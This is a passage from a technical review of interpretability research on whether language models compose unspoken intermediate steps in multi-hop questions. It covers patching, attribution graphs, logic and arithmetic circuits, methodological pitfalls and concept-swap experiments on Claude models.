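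Back-patching produced the right answer on 32% to 66% of the questions that the models had got wrong despite having learned both facts, depending on the model and position. At the last token, it worked best from upper layers into lower ones. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the upper layers of small transformers couldn't look up a fact that training had never required them to look up.

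The success rates come from a lenient test, however, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as rescued if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. When a model knows both facts, the right answer may already be near the top of its predictions, so a disturbance unrelated to a missing hop could sometimes move it into first place. Luck probably doesn't explain all the successes, because they are concentrated in particular layers. A search with the same number of patches from unrelated prompts would show how much luck contributes. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical method, since nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

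Ghandeharioun and colleagues had earlier tried something similar on 46 questions, including one about the current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script. They took the state at the end of the company's description and inserted it just before the description began, so that the model could use it to complete "The current CEO of". Accuracy rose from 20% to 50%, again counting a question as correct if any pair of layers worked. Asking the model to think step by step gave 36%, but they allowed it only 20 tokens, hardly enough to write out the steps.

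Failures can also have causes other than late completion. Pan and colleagues describe work by Yu and colleagues in which the bridge entity scored higher than the final answer, so the model completed the first hop but gave the result of that hop as its answer.

### Final answers that appear first

Pan and colleagues take results like these as evidence that models solve the hops in order, each at a deeper layer than the last. If so, the order should be clearer in longer questions. Xukai Liu and colleagues tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* (January 2026), using questions with up to four hops, and found that the final answer could become decodable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity.

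They applied Biran and colleagues' version of Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. The table gives the average earliest layer at which they could decode each entity, for questions where the model answered every hop and the full question correctly. The subject is the entity named in the question, such as Dallas.

| Model and question length | First bridge entity at the subject | Final answer at the last token |
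| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, two hops | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, three hops | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, four hops | 5.61 | 4.24 |
| GPT-J-6B, two hops | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J-6B, three hops | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J-6B, four hops | 5.37 | 9.47 |

The two-hop averages agree with Biran and colleagues. In Llama's four-hop questions, the answer appears more than a layer before the first bridge entity, the reverse of what a hop-by-hop account predicts. GPT-J's averages don't show this reversal, but at the last token its four-hop answers also appear before any bridge entity (layer 9.47, compared with 10.27 for the earliest bridge entity).

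Averages across questions can mislead, so the researchers also compared the two layers within each question for Llama 3. They could decode both entities in 258 two-hop questions, and the answer came first in 37% of these, even though the two-hop averages show no inversion. The proportion rose to 46% with three hops and 70% with four.

### How much of the inversion is noise?

The earliest layer at which a name appears is a fragile measurement, because a single chance mention can determine it. Each hidden state in this set-up is inserted into every layer of the decoding prompt, with three outputs each time, which makes 96 texts per state in a 32-layer model. If each text independently had a 1% chance of mentioning the right country by accident, at least one of the 96 would do so 62% of the time. The texts aren't independent, so the real figure would differ, but common names are clearly more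 likely to appear by accident. An inversion could therefore appear just because the longer questions more often have a common country or city as their answer.

Xukai Liu and colleagues were aware of this and repeated the analysis with only the 10% of outputs most similar to the question, selected either across the whole dataset or within each question. The inversion in Llama's four-hop averages remained under both filters, but it shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 with the first and 0.78 with the second. Some other early readings moved a lot. For Llama's three-hop questions, the average layer at which the answer first appeared at the subject token rose from 2.63 to 6.79 with the second filter. Much of the earliest signal therefore seems to be noise, and a difference of 0.17 layers is weak evidence. The steady increase with question length is better evidence, although the question-by-question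 figures come from a single model.

Even a clean inversion wouldn't show that the model had computed the answer first. The last token might encode only the expected type of answer and the question's rough topic, and the decoding run could guess the answer from those. The bridge entity might also be present earlier in a form that Patchscopes can't decode. And a model that composes hops need not resolve them in order, as pointer doubling shows for links given in the prompt.

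### Recall and extraction

The explanation in *Layer-Order Inversion* is that early MLPs recall many related facts at once and later attention layers extract the ones that fit the question. Recall occurs through the layers at one token, but it also occurs across tokens, as each new word makes some answers more likely. The last token can therefore favour the final answer before the model has worked out every bridge entity. The researchers compare this early signal to intuition. They write the probability of an answer as a mixture of routes:

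$$P(\text{answer}) \approx P(\text{hops}) \prod_i P(e_i \mid e_{i-1}, r_i) + P(\text{direct})\, P(\text{answer} \mid \text{direct}) + \dots$$

For Dallas, the product is the probability of recalling Texas from Dallas times the probability of recalling Austin from Texas. The second term covers recalling Austin directly, and the dots stand for any other routes. A model can use several routes at once, so a clear hop-by-hop pattern in one question may only mean that this route was the most likely.

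To test whether the early signal affects the answer, they added noise to the subject's embedding, ran the model, and copied the resulting states one at a time into a normal run, measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing early states near the end of the prompt lowered that probability more than replacing states at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, replacing states near the end lowered it much less than replacing states at the subject.

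The two parts of the evidence therefore come from different models. Llama 3 shows the inversion on average, but early states near the end of the prompt have little influence on its answers. GPT-J depends more on those states, but on average its answers don't appear before the first bridge entity. The intervention also replaces a whole state, so it can't show that an early guess at the answer is the part of the state that affects the output.

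Recall and extraction is still a reasonable account of why models sometimes answer correctly without knowing one of the hops. It can also explain most of the other results, including back-patching, as the effect of stronger early recall in that case. This flexibility is a weakness, because the mixture includes the hop-by-hop route and can fit either order of appearance. To support it over composition, an experiment would have to show that the model still gives the same answer when the researcher removes the bridge entity.

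### Two routes to the answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick found evidence that the same model solves different tasks in different ways. They gave Llama 3 3B ten worked examples and a new input, without stating the task. The examples might pair English words with the Spanish for their antonyms. They then used the logit lens to look for the intermediate result at every layer and every token of the query. They measured its reciprocal rank, which is 1 if its token ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on.

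The peak value was below 0.1 or at least 0.5 in 82% of correctly solved examples, so the intermediate result was usually either clearly present or almost absent. The contrast between the antonym and film-director tasks held for nearly every example. Tasks with the same formal structure could also differ, since the intermediate sum appeared in some arithmetic tasks but not in others that changed only the number to be added.

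Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that whether a model goes through an intermediate result or directly to the answer depends on how it represents the task's inputs and outputs. In some embedding spaces, a relation corresponds to a fixed offset, so adding the same vector to any country's embedding gives roughly its capital. For each task, they fitted a single offset from the input's embedding to the answer's unembedding vector. The better this offset worked, the weaker the trace of an intermediate result ($r^2 = 0.65$ across tasks). If one step is enough to reach the answer, the bridge entity may be unnecessary.

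The correlation held in four other models, but it doesn't show that the models apply such an offset. A task whose answers are all years may fit well simply because the vectors for years resemble each other. Decoding the states with Patchscopes instead of the logit lens also gave a weaker correlation ($r^2 = 0.30$). Examples are classed as "direct" partly because the lens finds no bridge entity, so some may contain one in a form that it misses.

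They also tested whether the visible intermediate results matter. They took a state with a clear trace of the antonym from a run that translated one word's antonym into German, and inserted it into a run that translated another word's antonym into Spanish. On average, the model moved towards the Spanish for the inserted antonym, as it should if it uses the antonym as an input to translation. But it moved slightly more towards the German for the inserted antonym, so the state also carried something about the German task. The effects were smaller for questions about companies, and smaller still for those where the lens had found no bridge entity. Pan and colleagues also describe evidence for the direct route, citing Ju and colleagues, who found neurons that link the first entity straight to the last.

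The route a model used was only weakly related to its accuracy. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured failures with the compositionality gap, the share of cases in which a model gets each hop right but the combination wrong. On four tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% in the one with 405 billion, and from 74% in the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters to 49% in the one with 32 billion. The gap was no smaller in the instruction-tuned 405-billion Llama model than in the 70-billion one.

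The gap was smaller for models that write out their reasoning, at 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini against 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1 against 41% for DeepSeek-V3. This doesn't show that they compose better within a forward pass, because they could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering. Some of the gap comes from the prompts, since a model has to infer a two-step task from examples alone. When the researchers added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models got larger, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it.

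### Do models carry out instructions in stages?

Composite instructions are slightly different from multi-hop questions because the model has to combine operations as well as facts. *Internal Chain-of-Thought* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 two-step tasks in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. (This is not the Yang group that measured the two hops.) In one task, the model sees five examples such as "fast → Slow" and has to give the capitalized antonym of a new word.

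Their main test blocks all attention to the examples from a chosen layer onward. If the block starts at the first layer, the model can't learn the task at all. If it starts somewhat later, the model gives the intermediate answer, "slow", and if it starts later still, the model gives the final answer, "Slow". Accuracy for the intermediate answer falls as accuracy for the final answer rises. The researchers conclude that the model learns the first subtask from the examples at an earlier layer than the second.

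They then checked whether the model represents the subtasks separately. They averaged the state at the last token over many composite prompts and inserted it into prompts for a single subtask that contained no examples. For each subtask, they calculated

$$\text{strength} = \frac{A_{\text{patched}} - A_{\text{zero}}}{A_{\text{examples}} - A_{\text{zero}}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy with the inserted state, with no help, or with ordinary examples. A strength of 1 means that the state is as useful as the examples. The average over six representative tasks in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.66, but it varied widely. In the task above, the state was worth 0.92 for antonyms and only 0.24 for capital letters. It also came from the best layer for each subtask, which raises the figures somewhat.

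These two tests concern when the model identifies each rule, not when it applies it. A model could identify the antonym rule before the capital-letter rule and still apply both in the same layers. The researchers rely on the logit lens for the order of execution. It shows the intermediate answer peaking in the middle layers before the final answer overtakes it. In the antonym task, iterative refinement would produce the same pattern, since a model that first predicts a word and then corrects its capitalisation is adjusting one prediction. Tasks such as choosing the last country in a list and naming its capital are more convincing because the intermediate and final answers are different words.

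The masking test gave less clear results on 69 realistic prompts from TRACE, a benchmark of complex instructions. The researchers hid only the constraints on the answer, again from a chosen layer onward, and another language model scored how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met them. Scores for output format rose sharply when the masking started between layers 17 and 20, while scores for tone and required content rose gradually. Different constraints therefore seem to take effect at different depths. This isn't evidence that later layers build on the result of an earlier step, because requirements such as JSON format and a friendly tone don't depend on each other.

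## Tracing and altering circuits in pretrained models

A probe can only detect what a researcher thinks to look for. Lindsey and colleagues instead mapped as many of the features that contributed to an answer from Claude 3.5 Haiku as they could, then altered some of them to check the map. They call these maps attribution graphs and introduce them with the Dallas question.

### How an attribution graph works

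Individual neurons make poor units for such a map because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using units that respond to something more specific. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method. Each unit, or feature, reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

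$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ is the activity of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitation of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises feature activity, so few features are active at once. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by reading passages that activate it.

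Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model" that only roughly copies the original. In a small 18-layer model, the replacement with the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, and freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the copy matches the original exactly on that prompt, so the match doesn't show that the two work in the same way.

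Freezing those values makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activity and $w_{s \to t}$ sums every direct route between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The target's input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Texas feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", and that a feature for capitals has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.4. They contribute 2 and 1.2. If the target's threshold is 2.5, it becomes active only when both are present, which is feature composition in its simplest form.

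Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the error terms. An error node has no incoming edges, so tracing stops there. The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

### The Dallas graph

The prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both feed a "say Austin" group, and both also raise the logit for "Austin" directly. Besides this two-step path, the graph has positive edges straight from the Dallas features to "Austin".

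Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by inhibiting groups of features in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened Texas and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not Texas. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most direct test of the bridge entity, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from the Oakland version of the prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

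This is good evidence that the model uses Texas to reach Austin on this prompt. Swapping in another state's features might only trigger an ordinary state-to-capital lookup, but the edges from Texas to "Austin" come from the unaltered run. The tests are less informative about how much Texas normally contributes. "Inhibiting" features meant setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activity, a bigger change than removing them, and Ameisen and colleagues say they typically used whichever layer gave the largest effect. Some swaps to places that aren't US states needed a stronger injection.

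The direct path from Dallas is harder to interpret because the transcoder may have partly created it. Training penalises a feature according to the length of the single vector formed by joining all its output vectors. For a feature that writes equally strongly to four layers, this length is only twice that of a feature that writes to one. The total penalty can therefore be lower when a single early feature writes the results of several steps than when separate features are active at each step. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small Boolean network with a known circuit, where a transcoder could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step ones. It also gives preliminary evidence of similar distortions in real language models.

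Ameisen and colleagues describe a case much like the Dallas one, using the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". A version with separate transcoders for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another through several layers, but the cross-layer version did not show this exchange. In the Dallas graph, a Dallas feature might likewise write "Austin" directly even where the real model reaches "Austin" through Texas. Because this bias favors direct paths, the two-step path is the safer finding.

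### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues found attribution graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They drew their published examples from these successes and describe the examples as existence proofs, so we can't infer from the Dallas result how often the model answers two-hop questions this way. According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, other groups have since re-implemented the method for open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, which makes wider surveys possible.

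The graphs also get less reliable as chains get longer, so claims about three or four hops would depend on the least accurate part of the method. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they disturbed both the corrected copy and the real model, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over later layers.

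Another problem is that, with attention weights frozen, a graph shows what a head copied but not why it attended there. Ameisen and colleagues describe a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph for the answer "B" shows that the model copied a letter from beside the right option, but not how it identified 1945 as right. They found many cases in which this made the graphs "essentially useless". This limitation matters less in the Dallas example, where the main steps are lookups of stored facts. In the example with the invented provinces of Tarn and Velm, finding the right sentence in the prompt is most of the problem, and a graph might show little more than that the model had copied "Osk". Studying variable routing therefore requires experiments on the attention heads themselves.

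### From a question to a rule to a fact

*A Implies B* (2024) studies small logic problems in Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. A prompt might give the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", state that A and D are true and B is false, and ask about C. After four or six worked examples, the model writes a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, "A is true". To produce that first "A", the model has to find the rule about C, and then the fact that satisfies the rule, before it writes anything. If the question is about E, the first letter should be D.

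The researchers patched attention heads between the two versions of the question and found four families of heads that mattered. The table shows these families in Gemma-2-9B. The attention figures are averages for one typical head in each family, and those for the last three families exclude the worked examples.

| Family | Layers | Main target of attention | Score without this family |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
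| Rule-locating (4 heads) | 19–23 | The conclusion of the queried rule (over 85%) | −0.97 |
| Rule-moving (3 heads) | 20–24 | The letter in the question (about 50%) | −0.40 |
| Fact-processing (4 heads) | 24–26 | The sentence with the right fact (about 60%) | 0.17 |
| Decision (2 heads) | 28–30 | The letter that begins the answer (about 80%) | −1.11 |

The last column comes from a test of whether these 13 heads are enough. The researchers ran the model on the question about C but gave every other head the output it would have produced for the question about E. A score of 1 means the model prefers "A" to "D" as strongly as it normally does, and −1 means an equally strong preference for "D". The 13 heads together scored 0.94, but leaving out any one family removed most or all of the preference.

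That is strong evidence that the circuit needs all four families, but weaker evidence that the intact model needs them, because the frozen heads could not compensate. Like any patching test, it also misses heads that do the same thing in both prompts.

A finer experiment tested what the rule-locating heads do. The researchers swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't affect the answer, and patched only the keys at those positions. Keys are the vectors that determine how much attention a position attracts. Patching the keys of the rule-locating heads had the largest effects, as expected if these heads find rules by their content. When the researchers swapped the truth values in the facts, the fact-processing heads had the largest effects.

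The order of the families fits the account of composition across layers quite well, although neighbouring families overlap in depth. The pretrained models do most of this computation only after they reach the question, whereas Wu and colleagues' purpose-trained model resolved variables at the assignment lines, before the query appeared. The circuit also varies with model size. In Gemma-2-27B, some fact-processing heads affect the output without going through the decision heads, and additional heads respond to the words "and" and "or".

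Models have no stored answers about single letters, so these problems give better evidence of general routing than a question about a famous city does. But every problem used the same template, and the experiments didn't include longer chains. Even on the version that used only "or", Mistral-7B gave correct proofs 70% of the time and Gemma-2-9B 83%. The 27-billion-parameter model got 86% on the full version. The result supports the middle claim for this kind of problem but doesn't settle the strong claim.

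### Heads that represent roles instead of words

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, went further towards showing that a model can route any content. This is a third Yang group, separate from the ones that studied multi-hop questions and composite instructions. Yang and Campbell's group gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern made from random words, followed by an incomplete third. If the examples follow an ABA pattern, such as "lamp river lamp" and "stone apple stone", the model should complete "cat door" with "cat". In an ABB pattern, the second word repeats, so the right answer is "door". The model got 95% right.

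They found three kinds of attention head, each in a different part of the network:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, attend from the third word of each example to the earlier word it matches. They write down the third word's role, A or B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use the roles from the examples to predict the role of the missing word.
- Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the word that has this role in the incomplete example and copy it.

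To separate roles from words, Yang and colleagues used two prompts. The first contains "lamp river lamp" and ends with "cat door", and the second contains "river lamp lamp" and ends with "door cat". Both examples end in "lamp", and both prompts should produce "cat", but the final "lamp" has role A in the first and role B in the second. The researchers took the output of early heads at the third word of the second prompt's example and patched it into the same position in the first. If those heads carry the role, the model should now answer with the word in role B, "door", which is wrong for both prompts, whereas the answer should stay the same if they carry only the word. The outputs shifted toward "door". The same swap at the end of the prompt identified the symbolic induction heads.

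Removing heads gave similar results. Disabling the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Getting the same effect from the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers required disabling almost all of them.

Here later layers use a feature that earlier layers computed, and the feature stands for a role that any word can fill. However, the heads' outputs still carry some information about the particular words, so Yang and colleagues conclude that the model only approximates symbol processing. The task is also simple, because recognising a repeated word and reproducing the pattern takes several operations but doesn't require a chain of facts.

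The same behaviour can come from other mechanisms. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) trained small transformers from scratch on a similar task. These models also developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two kinds. Instead, they held the two query words in separate parts of the final position's state, and the rule determined which word rotated into the part that produces the output. Even plain MLPs, which have no attention, developed comparable role representations.

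The variety of the training data mattered most. Li and Webb swapped the average vectors for roles A and B and counted how often the answer switched to the one the opposite rule would give. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the swap worked 5% of the time after training on two rules and 95% after training on ten. In another experiment, they gradually restricted words to a single role during training. The swap's success rate fell from 98% with no restricted words to nearly zero when every word had a fixed role. Accuracy on familiar kinds of prompts stayed almost perfect, so correct answers alone weren't enough to tell whether a model represented roles. The great variety of ordinary text might explain why pretrained models develop such mechanisms, but these experiments don't test that directly.

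### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

The logic circuit depends mainly on attention heads, whereas arithmetic depends much more on MLPs and looks far less like a sequence of steps. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) studied two-number problems such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. These components account for 96% of the model's performance by the paper's measure.

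Only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are needed in those MLPs. Many respond to simple numerical patterns, and an automatic procedure matched 91% of the important ones to at least one such pattern. For example, one neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the logits of numbers in that range. No single pattern is enough to pick out an answer, but several together can be. In a simplified example, if one neuron favours 150 to 180, another favours 140 to 165, and a third favours numbers ending in 8, only 158 gets support from all three.

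Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they disabled the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on problems that fit it fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. Disabling neurons from several relevant heuristics at once lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number from irrelevant ones. The heuristics also help explain the model's errors. Problems it got wrong had more relevant heuristic neurons than those it got right, but these neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

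Nikankin and colleagues also found neurons that respond to one of the two numbers and often write features for later layers instead of possible answers. They call these indirect heuristics, and they suggest at least some dependence between layers. Feature composition requires such dependence, which would be absent if every neuron read only the original numbers and added its own small contribution towards an answer.

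Ameisen and colleagues found clearer connections when they traced additions such as 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for sums ending in 5. Other features estimate the size of the sum. Later features combine the last digit and the size into increasingly precise sums, until the model reaches 95. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer the phrase "Graph of Heuristics". Their interventions support the idea that the last digit and the size have separate pathways.

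This does count as composition, in my reading of the middle claim.

The model computes that the sum ends in 5, and later layers use that result. These intermediate results differ from the ones in written addition, where a person carries a 1 from 6 + 9 to the tens column. This evidence gives the strong claim little support, because a large collection of narrow rules may not work outside the range of numbers it covers. Tokenisation may matter too. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that treat a number such as 226 as one token, and they note that models that read one digit at a time might use different methods.

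### Patches that create the effect they look for

An intervention can change an answer in the predicted way without touching anything the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number $x$, stores it in three hidden units as $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

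Only the third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

We now patch from an input of 7 into an input of 3 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the first two units. The original state is $(3, 0, 3)$ and the source state is $(7, 0, 7)$. They differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two units, giving $(5, 2, 3)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 3 = 7$ because the patch uses the difference in the irrelevant first unit to switch on the inactive second unit. This result could be mistaken for evidence that the patch has found where the network stores its input.

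The same thing happens in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence like "Mary and John went out, and John gave the milk to", the model should answer "Mary". Makelov and colleagues used an optimisation method called distributed alignment search to find single directions that seemed to encode which name came first. They searched the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model on average preferred the wrong name.

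| What the patch replaced | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found by optimisation | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part of it that later weights can read | 14% | 128% |

Patching one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than patching the entire MLP, which is a warning sign. Removing the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero also eliminated most of the effect. The effect of patching a direction in the residual stream persisted under the same check.

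Makelov and colleagues recommend checks like these rather than abandoning subspace patching, and they argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. Wu and colleagues swapped digits and variable names in the residual stream, so the illusion is less likely to explain their results. The California features in the Dallas experiment came from a transcoder trained to imitate MLPs rather than from a search for directions that make the model output "Sacramento", so this particular illusion is less of a concern there.

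Backup components can also hide a mechanism that the model uses. If deleting the representation of Texas left the answer "Austin" unchanged, a backup path might have taken over. It helps to disable components in groups, as Yang and colleagues did, or to freeze the other components, as in *A Implies B*. Both methods take the model further from its normal operation, so they need controls that disturb the model by a similar amount.

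### Maps that fit any algorithm

A more general objection concerns causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if interventions on the two have matching effects. To test whether a model computes Texas as an intermediate step toward answering Austin, a researcher needs an alignment map, a function that identifies which part of a hidden state corresponds to the algorithm's "state" variable. The researcher swaps that part between prompts and measures how often the model's answer matches the algorithm's after the same swap, a rate called interchange intervention accuracy.

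*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map between hidden states and an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex, nearly any algorithm fits any network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always produce different hidden states and that, for each possible output, every layer has a hidden state that produces it. Roughly, a powerful enough map can then recover the whole input from the hidden state, work out what the algorithm would answer, and choose a new state that produces that answer. The map is then carrying out the algorithm itself, much as a powerful probe can compute a sum that the model never computed.

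They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. With Pythia models and a task similar to the one with Mary and John, non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy even on networks with random weights. The maps also fitted the algorithm to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that couldn't do the task. A perfect score on this measure alone is therefore not evidence that a model has learned the algorithm.

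One response is to allow only linear maps, as most studies do. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, so they did distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. But this restriction assumes that models store the relevant information linearly, and the test may miss an intermediate result stored in another form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

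They also acknowledge that their theorem only proves that a suitable map exists. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that the map would work on new inputs. Testing generalisation is therefore useful, but testing on held-out examples isn't enough, because they already measured accuracy that way. A harder test for the Dallas question would be to learn a map from some countries' cities and capitals, apply it to countries it wasn't trained on, and repeat the procedure on an untrained network.

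The theorem is also a weaker objection to experiments that don't learn a map. *A Implies B* and Yang and colleagues patched the entire outputs of attention heads. These patches are cruder because they replace everything a head has written, so the researcher has to choose prompts that isolate the relevant variable. The two "lamp" examples do this well because the word at the patched position is the same in both and only its role changes.

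## Swapping unspoken concepts: Anthropic's 2026 workspace experiments

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) ran some of the most direct tests of whether models use unspoken intermediate results. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they swapped one concept for another in the hidden states of Anthropic's Claude models and left the rest of each state unchanged. Unlike the learned alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues criticised, this method isn't fitted to produce the expected answer. The "workspace" in the title comes from a theory of how the brain shares information, but the experiments are relevant to composition whether or not that comparison holds.

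### The Jacobian lens

Suppose a researcher nudges the hidden state at some layer in a particular direction. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and makes some words more likely, either immediately or later in the text. For a very small nudge this effect is approximately linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it. The Jacobian for a single prompt also reflects what the model happens to be doing with a concept in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged over 1,000 prompts:

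$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. To read a hidden state, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own normalisation and unembedding:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

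This is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix turns it into the logit lens. In one example, the unspoken intermediate was "Mars" and the answer was "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars", but gave meaningless fragments below layer 58. (Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of depth, from 0 to 100.) The tuned lens skipped "Mars" and showed "red" from layer 38 onward.

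The lens also gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction, called a J-lens vector, which on average makes the model more likely to say that token. To swap two concepts, the researchers put their vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, work out how much of each the hidden state contains, and exchange the two amounts:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

$V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. If a state contains 5 units of the "spider" vector and 1 of the "ant" vector, the swap subtracts 4 units of "spider" and adds 4 of "ant". The part of the state orthogonal to both vectors doesn't change.

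### Changing the unspoken step

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" at every position, the top prediction changed from 8 to 6. The "ant" vector is built to make the model say "ant", not "6", so a later step probably used the animal as an input.

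The intermediate can also be a strategy rather than a stored fact. Another prompt gives the model a series of choices between A and B that ends in A, then describes the last outcome as having made the model happy or sad. The model has to decide whether to repeat the choice or switch. At the final full stop, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping the two strategies reversed the model's choice in both versions. "Switch" leads to B only because the previous choice was A, so the model has to combine the strategy with something else in the prompt.

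In a larger test, the researchers used 50 two-hop factual questions and replaced each true intermediate with a random concept from the same category. The swap made the predicted new answer the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With one trial per question, the 95% interval around 70% runs from about 56% to 81%, so the larger models' apparent advantage is uncertain. Sonnet answers nearly all these questions correctly without the swap, but the swap failed on almost a third of them, and how the model reaches those answers is unclear.

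### Is the answer hidden inside the intermediate?

The "spider" vector might contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared the effects of swapping the intermediate and swapping the answer at different depths. If both swaps worked by changing the answer, they should take effect in the same layers. Instead, the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier.

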